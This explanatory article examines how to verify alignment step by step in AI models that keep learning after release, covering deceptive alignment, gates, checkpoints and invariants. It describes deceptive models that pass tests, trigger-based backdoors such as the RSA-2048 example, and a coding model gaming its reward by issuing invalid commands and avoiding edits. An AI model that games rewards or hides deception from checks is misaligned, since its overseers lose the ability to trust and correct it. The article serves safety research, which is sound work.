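# Verifying alignment step by step in AI models that keep learning after release

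## Checking a model step by step, and what changes when it never stops learning

Stepwise verification is a proposed way to establish trust in an AI model. Overseers show that the first recorded version is acceptable and that each update preserves acceptability, so every later version is acceptable too. The idea developed around models that finish training before release. Many AI systems now keep changing after release because of what users tell them and what they record for themselves, so there is no final update.

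### Training, checkpoints and release

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives probabilities for the text that comes next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine what the function does. Training sets the weights automatically. A program runs the model on examples, scores its output with a formula called the loss, works out which small change to each weight would improve the score, makes those changes and repeats the process. The usual method is gradient descent, and each round of changes is called an update, or step.

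Engineers save copies of the weights during training. Each copy is called a checkpoint, though the word also covers any recorded state of a learning system that someone can check. Early updates to the weights teach the model to predict text. Later updates, in a phase called post-training, teach it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and generally behave as its developer wants. The developer then tests the resulting model and releases it.

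The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sums up this life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing keeps the weights fixed while people use the model, so users get the model that evaluators tested, and the results stay valid until the developer releases a new version and tests again.

### The inductive argument

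Mathematical induction is a way of proving a statement for every whole number by proving it for the first one and then proving that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Stepwise verification has the same form. Here M₀ is the model at the start, Mₖ is the model after k updates, and A(M) means that model M is acceptable.

- First case: A(M₀) holds.
- Step: for every k, if A(Mₖ) holds and the overseers permit the next update, then A(Mₖ₊₁) holds.
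- Conclusion: A(Mₙ) holds for every n.

The property A is the invariant, which every permitted update must preserve. Overseers don't have to judge Mₙ from scratch, because they can compare it with the model one update earlier, which they already have grounds for trusting. In mathematics, a single proof covers the step for all values of k, but people who oversee neural networks usually have no such proof. They examine updates one at a time with tools that sometimes err, and a single bad approval removes the grounds for trusting every later model.

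### Hubinger's acceptability agenda

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, built a research agenda around this kind of step-by-step checking around 2020. He was worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model understands its training well enough to behave well throughout it while pursuing a different goal. The agenda starts with a model too simple to do this. As training makes the model more capable, an overseer uses transparency tools, which are methods for examining the inside of the network, to judge at every stage whether the model is still acceptable. Training is steered away from any model that fails. If a model always has to become unacceptable before it can become deceptive, this process prevents deceptive models from arising, so nobody has to detect one.

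Hubinger spelled out what would have to be true for this to work, using three yes-or-no properties of a model M. S(M) means that M is not catastrophic, for instance not deceptive. A(M) means that M is acceptable, which should be something easier to look for. O(M) means that the overseer believes A(M). Two conditions link them:

- A(M) → S(M). An acceptable model is never catastrophic.
- S(M) and O(M) → A(M). When a model is not catastrophic, the overseer's approval is correct.

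The condition on the overseer is deliberately weak, since it allows for a catastrophic model that fools the overseer completely. Training therefore has to avoid catastrophic models, which requires three further conditions. First, training must not begin with a catastrophic model. Second, no single update may turn a model with all three properties into a catastrophic one, so a buffer of harmless models that the overseer rejects must lie between them. Third, training must lead away from catastrophic models when it is inside that buffer.

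Together these conditions yield the inductive step. Suppose Mₖ has all three properties. Because of the buffer, one update cannot make it catastrophic, so S(Mₖ₊₁) holds. If the overseer approves Mₖ₊₁, the approval is correct, so A(Mₖ₊₁) also holds and the argument can repeat. If the overseer disapproves, the model is in the buffer. Hubinger planned to handle that case by including the overseer's judgement in the loss, so that gradient descent would pull the model back. A blunter remedy is a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects an update before it takes effect. In this case the gate would discard the update and return to Mₖ.

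The scheme depends mostly on the buffer, which is hard to guarantee. A small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour, and overseers who lack the resources to check after every update need a buffer several updates wide. Hubinger also described how the buffer might vanish unnoticed. Early in training, the overseer catches every lapse into deception because the model is bad at it, but later a more capable model hides its deception from the start. The buffer consists of harmless models that the scheme forbids, so a wide one may exclude models that do their job better than any it allows. Much depends on the choice of A, which is also where Stuart Armstrong's objection to alignment by induction applies. Hubinger listed these conditions without showing that any particular property meets them all, and he left the agenda unfinished.

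### Why check during training

An overseer could instead wait for training to end and examine the result. Hubinger's earlier post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example of how that might fail. RSA-2048 is a very large number whose two prime factors nobody knew when he wrote the post. Imagine a model that behaves well unless its input contains those factors. Testers can't produce that input without factoring the number, so the model would pass every behavioural test while the factors remain unknown. Yet someone may well publish them one day, and the model could verify them at once.

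Looking inside the finished model for deception also has problems. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, rules out any general procedure for deciding whether a program will behave deceptively. Finding no deception shows only that the model is not deceptive yet. And if developers train an already deceptive model to look honest to their tools, gradient descent may make the deception harder to detect without removing it.

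Hubinger's later *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) ranks the tools that such work would need in eight levels of difficulty, six of which concern training. Some of these six are about understanding why a model developed as it did, update by update. Others are about tools that stay accurate even when developers train the model on their output. Hubinger thought solving alignment would start to look within reach at the sixth level, where tools can establish that a feature is absent from the whole model, even when the model is trained against them, provided it is not deceptive. To address deception, which was the risk he feared, he proposed precursor checking, in which developers use the tools to keep out some feature that a model needs before it can deceive, such as planning far ahead. This works only if the feature really is necessary, because a model that could become deceptive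 without it would still pass the check.

Tools that work on an already deceptive model rank higher because Hubinger thought such a model would be harder to overcome than gradient descent, which tools must withstand during training. Gradient descent is a simple process that moves in small local steps, which researchers could in principle follow. A deceptive model can plan, is possibly as clever as a person or cleverer, and has easy tricks available, such as behaving well until something very strange happens. Hubinger granted that gradient descent has the advantages of more direct access to the model's internals and far more computing power, and he offered the ordering as a guess. It is a reasonable guess, but the agenda relied on tools that did not exist. In 2022 researchers had early results on how particular abilities emerge during training but, by Hubinger's account, essentially nothing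 on tools that withstand training.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that the guarantee has to hold only along paths that training could take. Checking along the way also has a more practical benefit, which is that developers can trace when a problem began. If an overseer finds unacceptable behaviour, an older version of the model that is still trusted can help run a binary search through the saved checkpoints to find where the behaviour first appeared. Developers then retrain from just before that point.

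### Three ways to go on learning

Continual learning means lasting change in a system's behaviour caused by its experience after release. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three levels by where the change is located.

In-context learning happens within one session. If someone planning a dinner tells a chatbot that a guest cannot eat nuts, the chatbot leaves nuts out of its recipes for the rest of that conversation. A new conversation starts without that information.

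Storage-based learning uses an external store that outlives the session. The chatbot's memory feature saves a note about the nuts, and the system reads it back a month later. A coding assistant can similarly keep a file of its team's conventions. In both cases, the model's weights remain unchanged after release.

Parameter-based learning changes the model's weights. A commercial example is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from people's sessions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights, and tests the new checkpoint before putting it into service. The tests are a gate in the full sense, but the paper describes them as catching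 significant drops in performance, which are very different from deception. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions from a provider and one-off extra training at a user's request, because neither adapts continuously and autonomously. A new checkpoint every five hours must be close to that boundary.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doesn't count all three levels. It reserves the term for changes to the weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern reliably from a network. That is a good reason to fear parameter-based learning more, but the broader definition is more useful for verification, as the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues shows. They treat each output as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the new input and z is the state, which includes everything else that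 shapes the output, namely the weights, stored memory and current context. In a frozen system z stays fixed, but learning at any of the three levels changes it, so the same question can get a different answer from the one the evaluators saw.

Most language models still run with fixed weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it learns new ones. A network can also lose its safety training this way, because refusals depend on the same weights as skills.

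### What changes after release

Developers of frozen models have what Subramani, Arike and colleagues, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), call the last-mover advantage. They do safety training and safety testing after the rest of training, so no later learning can undo the safety training or make the test results out of date. When a model keeps learning in use, the most recent influence on it is whatever it has just encountered, and developers can't do a final audit because there is no final model.

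The same researchers explain in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* that evaluators would struggle to reproduce in advance a system with months of memories. They could fabricate a memory bank of the right size, but could hardly fabricate the chains of cause and effect that build up in real work. Removing dangerous material from the training data also protects less if the model can learn the same material later. How serious these problems become depends on whether there is a limit on how far updates can move the system from the checkpoint that evaluators tested, and on whether people can read what the system has learned.

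The inductive argument can still work when a model never stops learning, because induction can cover every model in an endless sequence. The difficulty is proving the inductive step, which now has to hold for unseen updates computed from data that nobody has selected.

Before release, a developer chooses the training examples and can remove those likely to teach bad habits. After release, the examples come from users and the tasks the system is given. Subramani and colleagues compare this to people learning on the job, where an employee rewarded for billable hours may become less honest about their time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. It sometimes refuses a request, the user objects, and the user usually had a legitimate purpose. Over thousands of such exchanges, the assistant refuses less and less,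 even though no one has attacked it. Attackers could also cause this change deliberately by feeding it poisoned data.

One released model also becomes many, because each copy meets different users, tasks and tools, and its state changes differently as a result. If m copies each undergo n updates, overseers must check m × n steps instead of n, since checking one copy's latest update does not verify another's. Stephanie Chan pointed out in her 2025 keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single static base model. Pacchiardi and colleagues think that testing after every adaptation would be ideal but is infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and to each user separately, so they propose forecasting how each system will change. Cursor avoids the extra checks by pooling its users' data into one shared sequence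 of checkpoints. A company that wants a model fitted to each customer loses this advantage, and Jackson and colleagues are already exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

### Possible benefits for alignment

Continual learning could also make faults easier to fix, as in two cases from Cursor's Composer model. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing, so Cursor began counting those commands as failures. Later the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if this had continued, but monitoring revealed the change and Jackson and colleagues altered the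 reward. They argue that real users expose this kind of cheating better than a simulated test does. However, both faults appeared in ordinary use, and deception of the kind Hubinger feared probably would not.

Subramani and colleagues expect similar benefits for alignment in general. When a system misbehaves in a situation its developer did not foresee, the developer could quickly retrain it, which might fix the problem more durably than the current practice of adding a line to its standing instructions. The researchers are unsure whether methods that work well for teaching skills after release will work as well for teaching good conduct. Monitors could also read memories written in plain language, and a system with a record of its past actions could explain them better, if it is honest.

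There is also a case against treating a frozen model as the safe choice. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) concerns systems that learn by trial and reward. It argues that the world around a fixed system changes until the system either degrades or needs people to step in, and that both outcomes carry risks. The paper adds that safety rules also keep changing, and that a system able to learn might adapt to a new rule without its developer training a replacement from scratch.

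## Deciding what counts as a checkpoint

The inductive argument relies on a sequence of checkpoints. During training, saved weights are enough for a checkpoint, but after release they leave out the system's notes and conversations. Overseers therefore have to decide what to record and how often to check it.

### The state and the behavioural profile

Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the state z as something that can change with every exchange. At turn t the system receives an input xₜ, produces an output yₜ and gets some feedback rₜ, such as a user's complaint or a failed software test. An update mechanism, written here as U, combines these with the old state to give the new one:

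zₜ₊₁ = U(zₜ, xₜ, yₜ, rₜ)

Depending on the system, U may extend the context, write a note or adjust the weights. The next input often depends on the last output, because the user reacts to it or because the system chose which file to open next. Each output is also partly random. Overseers therefore can't reliably rebuild a later state from only the release version and a log of what users typed, and they have to save the state itself.

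Nobody can judge a full state by inspecting it, because it includes billions of weights and hardly any correspond to a recognisable feature of behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise the state in a behavioural profile b, much as psychologists describe people by their traits instead of their genes and life history. The profile covers capabilities, such as how far ahead the system can plan, and propensities, such as how honest it is or how often it refuses harmful requests. Evaluators estimate both by testing the system.

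Two states with the same profile can still differ in important ways, because the profile leaves out specific facts the system has stored, such as a customer's billing record, and its affordances, meaning the tools and permissions that let it act. Suppose an office assistant passes its tests on Monday, and on Tuesday its user connects it to the company's bank account. Its scores for planning and honesty would stay the same, but its mistakes could now do far more damage. A useful checkpoint therefore needs to record the system's tools and permissions alongside its weights, memory and context, as well as the version of the software that writes and retrieves memories, because that software is part of U.

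The weights alone can be badly misleading, because a fingerprint of the weights file would be identical for a fresh coding assistant and for one whose notes include "this team may skip the security review". Context also matters. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that long conversations already weaken the safeguards of current models and make some of their answers worse. Recording a checkpoint between sessions, when the context is empty, is simplest, but it misses whatever happens within a session. This matters more for an agent that works on one task all day than for a chatbot that answers a single question.

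### Branches and joins

The states that descend from one release form a tree, with a branch for each user or organisation. A user's branch can also fork when two sessions start from the same memory and run at the same time.

Branches join again when copies of the system write to something they share. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service for companies that build agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. Several agents can use one memory store at once, with different permissions. For example, an organisation-wide store might be read-only, while each user's own store accepts new notes. If agents can write to the shared store, a note from one may affect all the others within hours. Cursor's pooled weight updates also join branches, since one new checkpoint combines what the model learned from many users.

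Merging states complicates the induction, because a merged state has several predecessors and can be unacceptable even if all of them were acceptable. Suppose one agent notes that it may approve large refunds itself when the manager is away, and another notes that the manager has left the company. Each note is harmless alone, but an agent that reads both may approve every large refund from then on. Overseers therefore have to check the merged state as well as the notes that went into it.

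When copies of a model share what they learn, there are fewer states to check, but a bad update reaches more people. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that agents that learn on the job will share memories or weight updates for efficiency. This sharing could also spread one copy's values to the rest. Sharing weights also saves money. Samuel Knoche explains in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) that providers cut costs by running many users' requests through the same weights together, which they couldn't do if each user had their own weights. Knoche expects weight updates to appear first where a provider can compute them offline and share them among many users. If that is right, personal copies will at first differ mainly in their memories.

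### Products that learn after release

Most current products learn by changing the text given to the model. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning as context management.

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts, which users often had to ask it to save. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system that the company began rolling out in June 2026. A background process reads past conversations and rewrites what the system remembers about each user. After a trip, for instance, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Because the memory can change while nobody is using the system, a check that runs only after conversations would miss some changes. Users can read and correct a summary of the memory, but a checkpoint needs the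 full record.

As Knoche describes, coding assistants load files of project conventions, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of each session. Agent skills are folders of instructions and resources that the system opens only when a task seems to need them. Both kinds of file are easy to save and compare. Skills are harder to test because a faulty one has no effect until a task triggers it, and a standard set of test questions may never trigger it.

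Anthropic's managed service, which entered public beta in April 2026, also stores memories as files. A log shows which agent and session each one came from, and developers can restore earlier versions. In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a research preview of a feature that regularly looks for patterns across the sessions of several agents and rewrites their memory accordingly. It can therefore join branches as well as update them. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or use a review as a gate. Reviewing takes time, though, and customers may be tempted to skip it because of the gains from memory. Anthropic reports that memory cut first-attempt errors by 97% in agents at the Japanese internet company Rakuten.

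Fewer products change their weights or other learned values. Besides Cursor, which retrains its models within hours, *Position* describes the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2021 Lyft introduced an algorithm that keeps learning which driver to send to which passenger. Before using it everywhere, Lyft ran switchback experiments, which alternate between an old and a new method over successive periods. The experiments tested the learning procedure, because the values learned by the day of the test would soon change. Such a test is much easier to interpret when the system only matches drivers with passengers.

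### Research methods that change the weights

Several research methods aim to let models keep learning in their weights after release, and they produce very different sequences of checkpoints.

SEAL, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in 2025, has a language model write its own training examples from new material. A training program then updates the model's weights on those examples. Each round produces a clear checkpoint, but the examples the model wrote have influenced its new weights.

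Test-time training changes a model's weights while it is working on an input. In Titans, a design from Google Research, a small memory network updates its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. The memory network's weights may change many times within one document. The largest experiment Knoche had found by early 2026 used 760 million weights, far fewer than commercial models have.

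Nested Learning, from the same team, updates different parts of a network at different speeds. Each block of weights stays fixed for a stretch of text and changes once at the end, with longer stretches for slower blocks. Overseers could perhaps save their most thorough checks for the slow blocks, which change less often and keep what they learn for longer. The team built a model called Hope with 1.3 billion weights and also added such blocks to an existing model with 8 billion.

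Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought Nested Learning wasn't a breakthrough and probably just made models forget a little less. Liu also warned in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* that when several learning systems run in parallel, people don't really know which one is making mistakes. That would make it harder to trace a fault to a particular update.

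Removable adapters are closer to everyday use. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, developers freeze the main model and train a small set of extra weights on top of it. According to Transformer, each adapter needs about as much memory as a short iPhone video, so a company could keep many versions for every customer. Deleting the adapter restores the original model. Google already lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way. However, Stephanie Chan's keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* classes adapters as a single-step solution, one that does not build up learning over time.

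### When to run a check

The strictest version of the inductive argument requires a check after every update. That is feasible with Composer's five-hour cycle, but hardly with Titans, whose weights may change in the middle of an answer.

Overseers can instead let updates accumulate and check them as a batch. If the changes take effect immediately, people will use unchecked states of the model until the check. If the system holds the changes back until the batch passes, the batch counts as one larger update and the induction still works, provided Hubinger's buffer is wide enough for it. Holding changes back also delays their use, so a chatbot whose new memories wait for a nightly check might suggest a nut recipe in a new conversation hours after its user mentioned a guest's allergy.

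Daily checks make the workload predictable but don't account for how much the model has changed. An assistant that sat idle gets the same check as one that spent the day reading emails from strangers. Overseers could instead run a check whenever the model's state differs from the last verified one by more than a set amount. They might measure the difference by comparing the weights or counting changed lines of memory. This is easy but unreliable, because one new line can remove a safeguard. The amount of new training data is also a poor measure. Chan cites a case in which training on a small collection of web text turned gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, back into a "base" model, which only continues text. Comparing answers to a fixed set of questions measures behaviour more directly, but it can only detect changes that affect those answers.

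If overseers measure change only from the last verified state, the system can drift any distance from the release version in steps that each look small. A second limit, measured from the release version, would stop this drift, but it would also stop some useful learning.

Whatever the interval, overseers should run the check on a copy, because test questions, like any other input, could change the live system's state. Chan warns that models may adapt to repeated evaluations, especially when the results become part of the learning signal. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose pausing learning during evaluations in a test environment. Overseers of a released system could similarly pause learning in a copy while they test it, then delete the copy.

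### How many checks, and at what cost

A central model updated once a day goes through 3,650 checkpoints in ten years. A million personal copies, each updated daily, go through 3.65 billion in total. Chan suggests two other scenarios. In one, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. In the other, half the world's adults (roughly 3 billion people) have a personal assistant that keeps learning. The last row below assumes each assistant updates once a day.

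| Arrangement | Checkpoints in ten years |
|---|---:|
| One central model, updated daily | 3,650 |
| One central model, updated every five hours | 17,520 |
| 500 company models, updated every minute | 2.6 billion |
| A million personal copies, updated daily | 3.65 billion |
| Assistants for half the world's adults, updated daily | 11 trillion |

The 500 company models update so often that they produce almost as many checkpoints as the million personal copies. If each company held its updates for one nightly check, the company models' total would fall from 2.6 billion to about 1.8 million.

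Suppose overseers can spend $10,000 a day. With one central model, they can spend it all on that day's checkpoint. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes an automated audit that puts a model through thousands of scenarios, and $10,000 might well pay for an audit of this kind. It would not pay for the full testing that precedes a major release, including attacks by human specialists, so overseers would have to do that less often.

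With a million copies, the same budget comes to one cent per copy. That might pay for a small model to read the day's new notes, or for a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a network as it runs. Chan reports that probes perform about as well as classifiers built from language models at a fraction of the cost, but she adds that researchers had not yet applied probes to continual learning and that probes would probably not be enough. Billions of cheap checks also create many chances for a false approval.

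Alternatively, the overseers could spend $10 on each of 1,000 random copies. If every one passes, and the check never misses a fault, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of all the copies are faulty. That still allows for about 3,000 faulty copies in a million, and nobody would know which they were. Sampling can therefore show how common a problem is without supporting the inductive step for a copy that nobody checked.

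If half the world's adults each had an assistant, the budget would fall to about one three-thousandth of a cent per assistant. Overseers could then probably afford only checks that run during normal use, such as probes and output filters, plus thorough tests of a tiny sample. If the assistants have the same weights and differ only in their memories, overseers can test the weights thoroughly once for everyone. Those tests should include a range of realistic memories, because a model that behaves well with an empty memory may misbehave with a full one.

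## Choosing the property to preserve and who checks it

A check can only show whether a checkpoint has a particular property, so overseers have to choose both the property and the checker. The checker could be a person, a fixed program or another AI model that also keeps learning.

### What an invariant needs

For the inductive argument to work, overseers must be able to check the invariant, it must rule out the harm they fear, and every permitted update must preserve it. Meeting only two of these requirements is fairly easy. "No version of this system will ever cause a disaster" rules out the harm and stays true if it is true at the start, but nobody can check it. A limit on the size of the weights file is easy to check and preserve, but a small file can hold a dangerous model. "This system has never seen instructions for making a nerve agent" rules out one kind of harm, and a developer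 who controls the training data can check it, but after release any user can make it false by pasting in a document that contains such instructions.

Checking has a theoretical limit too. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat an AI agent as a computer program and the gate as another program, which must always stop and answer "accept" or "reject". A sound gate accepts only real improvements, and a complete gate accepts all of them. They prove that no gate can be both if the agents may run for any length of time and may contain a copy of the gate. The proof constructs an agent that runs the gate on itself, then makes the verdict wrong by behaving badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The proof also works if the gate tests for acceptable agents instead of improved ones. Making the gate random or giving it a memory doesn't help. Hiding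 its code makes such an agent harder to find, but one still exists.

Overseers can manage without a perfect gate. A gate that requires a mathematical proof with every update can be sound, but it will reject infinitely many good updates. A gate that runs each candidate for a limited time on a limited set of tests can be both sound and complete, but only with respect to those tests. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, but the person can still be wrong.

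The hardest demand to meet under continual learning is that every update preserve the property, because good evidence about the first update may not apply to the rest. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two agents that have the same language model, the same rules for selecting changes and the same first update. One can go on to improve, while no later change affects the other's rewards. No measurement at the first update can distinguish them. The theorem is about improvement, and it allows code to affect behaviour in any way, so real systems may be more predictable. Still, a company that tests its learning procedure once and then lets it run needs a reason to think later updates will resemble the one it tested.

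### Armstrong's objection

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the most natural invariant, good behaviour, fails this demand. He was criticising a scheme by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, for building strong AI systems out of weaker ones. As Armstrong describes it, the scheme starts with a human, H, and a simple agent, A[0]. H works with many copies of A[0], and together they can do more than H could alone. Developers then build a faster, automated version of this team, which becomes A[1]. H works with copies of A[1] to produce A[2], and so on. Each agent helps check that the next one is still aligned with what people want.

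Armstrong's objection was that an agent might be well behaved only because it is weak. Suppose A[5] keeps a shop's accounts honestly. It may be honest by disposition, or it may never have worked out how to move money unseen. If A[6] is clever enough to work that out, the shop can infer very little about A[6] from A[5]'s good record. The same problem can arise in a released system without a successor, because a new tool or a useful note in its memory can give it opportunities it lacked before.

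Christiano replied that he meant something stronger by alignment. An aligned agent takes no unaligned actions, and it also judges the next agent in a way that preserves alignment, including the next agent's tendency to preserve it in turn. Alignment in this sense passes from each agent to the next by definition. Armstrong accepted that but found the concept far less intuitive. People would have to establish that A[0] is aligned, that every stronger agent it approves will be aligned, that every agent those agents approve will be aligned, and so on. This moves most of the difficulty from the inductive step to the first case.

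Armstrong expected any proposed concept of alignment, C, to end in one of four ways:

- C does not pass from one agent to the next.
- C already contains everything people want from the final system, so the induction works but does nothing.
- C passes from one agent to the next but is too narrow to make the final system a good one.
- C passes on and the final system is good, but only one or two steps of the induction were necessary.

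He offered the list as intuition and thought the first three outcomes were more likely. The third would mean that induction alone could not produce an AI system with good values. Hubinger's acceptability agenda could still succeed in that case, because it aims only to exclude catastrophic models and leaves ordinary training to make the model useful and well meaning.

Readers of Armstrong's post disagreed about how bad this was. One thought the situation was worse than he had described, since A[n] might not be capable enough to assess A[n+1] even if C would survive. Smaller steps would narrow the gap between the two agents, but taking more of them would add chances of failure. Another reader gave an example of a harmless trait that becomes harmful through repetition. If an AI system starts out using one watt of power and each round of improvement multiplies this by ten, then after ten rounds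 it uses 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

A more hopeful reader questioned the assumption that an agent pursues one simple goal. An agent could instead want to help people, know that it is unsure how best to do so, and ask them. It might go through many rounds of improvement while this remained true, and the induction would then serve a purpose. This seems the best answer to Armstrong, but learning after release can also change how an agent defers to people. Cursor's Composer model, for example, began consulting its users more often because that let it avoid a penalty, not because it had become keener to help them.

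Christiano's reply recurs in more recent plans to hand AI safety research over to AI systems. Part of behaving safely is trying to stay safe, so agents that begin safe should watch themselves and each other for signs of change. This works only if the agents are not faking good behaviour at the start and their methods of staying safe work about as well as human oversight would have.

### Four candidate invariants

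A limit on the failure rate is the easiest invariant to understand. Overseers might require that the system misbehave in no more than one in a thousand test conversations. They can check this today, but the check covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the tests provoke, and a deceptive model would pass.

Even for ordinary faults, a gate can miss a large decline in safety if it compares each new checkpoint only with the previous one. Suppose a system refuses 99% of dangerous requests at release, and the gate allows each update to lower that rate by up to 0.1 percentage points, because smaller differences are hard to tell from chance. After 100 updates, which would take three weeks at one every five hours, the system might refuse only 89%, and every update would have passed. Statisticians call the same effect in drug trials bio-creep. The mistake is to use "about as safe as the last one", which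 compares two checkpoints, as an invariant. A requirement that each checkpoint must meet on its own, such as "refuses at least 98% of dangerous requests", can't slip in this way.

A fixed standard doesn't help if the test misses what is getting worse. Moser and colleagues give an example with a set of tasks and a time limit. Each update makes the agent fast at one more task and makes it fail another that it used to do correctly but slowly. With ten tasks, the sequence runs as follows.

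| Updates so far | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Failed | Score within the time limit | True score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate measures an improvement every time, whether it compares the agent with the previous version or with the original. This can happen without an attack. A safety test that uses only short conversations could fail in the same way if the system were getting worse in long ones. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the quick test for each update and occasionally running a longer one. They don't know how fast the true score could fall if whatever proposes the updates adapted to that schedule.

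Overseers could instead require the system to stay close to a reference model, usually the release version. They would give both models the same inputs and compare the probabilities each assigns to different answers. A closeness limit covers harms that nobody thought to test for, because it restricts all change. But it also preserves the reference model's flaws and restricts useful changes, such as an assistant adapting its answers to a firm's methods. Measuring closeness on average can also hide rare exceptions. A model that departs from the reference in one conversation in a million is very close to it on average, but would still depart 100 times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

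Hubinger's usual example of an acceptability property is myopia, which means that a model cares only about its current task. A myopic model has no reason to behave well now to gain something later, so the property would rule out the deception he feared. Testers can't establish myopia from behaviour, because a patient deceiver and a myopic model might act identically for years. Myopia would also be hard to preserve in an agent that learns on the job. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that work lasting several weeks may push a model towards long-term planning, and customers will probably pay for that ability.

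The remaining candidate is the absence of a precursor to deception, as in Hubinger's precursor checking. A precursor can be knowledge as well as an ability. For instance, deception may require knowledge of how the developer monitors the model, which a model that learns from use could acquire after release. If the model stores what it learns as text, a filter can at least examine that text.

For now, overseers would do best to combine a failure rate with a closeness limit, both fixed at release, and to admit that this does little about deception. Checking for myopia and the absence of a precursor would do more, but nobody has the tools to do that yet.

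### When the meaning of the property changes

Another weakness of an invariant such as honesty is that the system's own concept of honesty might change. *Value systematization*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes one way this could happen. An agent that starts with many separate values may come to see them as special cases of one simpler, broader value. For example, some people who become utilitarians start with ordinary moral intuitions about honesty, loyalty and fairness, and end up caring about those things mainly as ways of increasing welfare. Ngo thinks how far this process goes depends on a preference for simple values and on conservatism, the tendency to keep existing ones.

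An AI system that values emotional connection with people and appearing trustworthy might combine these into the goal of gaining influence over people. One that values obedience and human morality might combine them into the goal of doing what a person would have wanted in some ideal situation. Ngo doesn't consider every such change bad, but he expects the changes to be hard to predict or detect. He also thinks AI systems may combine their values much less than people do, partly because people have smaller brains and so need simpler values.

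Systems that keep learning have more opportunity to change in this way because they can save the results of their reflection. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists several things that might prompt reflection. An agent may find that helpfulness and honesty conflict in some task and rank one above the other, encounter a situation where human preferences are unclear, or change its mind about a philosophical question such as what consciousness is. Developers may also encourage reflection deliberately. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how it wants the model to behave, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them. The researchers say that several colleagues disagree with them about whether reflection would trigger value systematization.

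A medical assistant might pass 500 test questions about honesty. After months of conversations with frightened patients, it might come to treat honesty as leaving people with beliefs they would be glad to have. It would still answer all 500 questions correctly, because both concepts give the same answers to them, but it would conceal a diagnosis from a patient who would be happier not knowing. The overseers would have checked for honesty at every checkpoint without detecting that the system's concept of it had changed.

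People disagree about whether the old values would be lost. In a discussion of Ngo's post, *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, one participant argued that broad values are only convenient summaries of specific ones, and that an ideal agent would remember which values it cared about for their own sake, although people often forget. Another replied that a broader concept can change the specific concepts it covers. For example, biologists before Darwin had a vague idea that organisms fit their surroundings, and his theory replaced that idea instead of summarising it. Similarly, an agent with two conflicting moral rules has no settled answer to what counts as lying until it finds a broader principle, which may give an answer its developers would reject. If the second participant is right, overseers can't assume that an old test still measures what it used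 to.

A closeness limit may miss a change in how an agent's goals relate to each other. Ngo points out that an agent could keep most of its goals while altering these relationships, so that honesty becomes a means to something else. The weights might differ only slightly, and he would prefer to measure which circuits inside the network cause each output. He also compares the agent to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. A check made before the agent gains power could be perfectly accurate and still fail to predict what the agent does afterward.

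Ngo also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. For example, a goal of acquiring resources might narrow to acquiring money if money is the only resource the model encounters in training. Concretization could protect against deception. If a model behaves well for the sake of a hidden goal that rarely affects its actions, training may remove the hidden goal and keep the good behaviour, because that is simpler. Nobody knows which process would be stronger in a system that learns for years.

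### Frozen checkers and learning checkers

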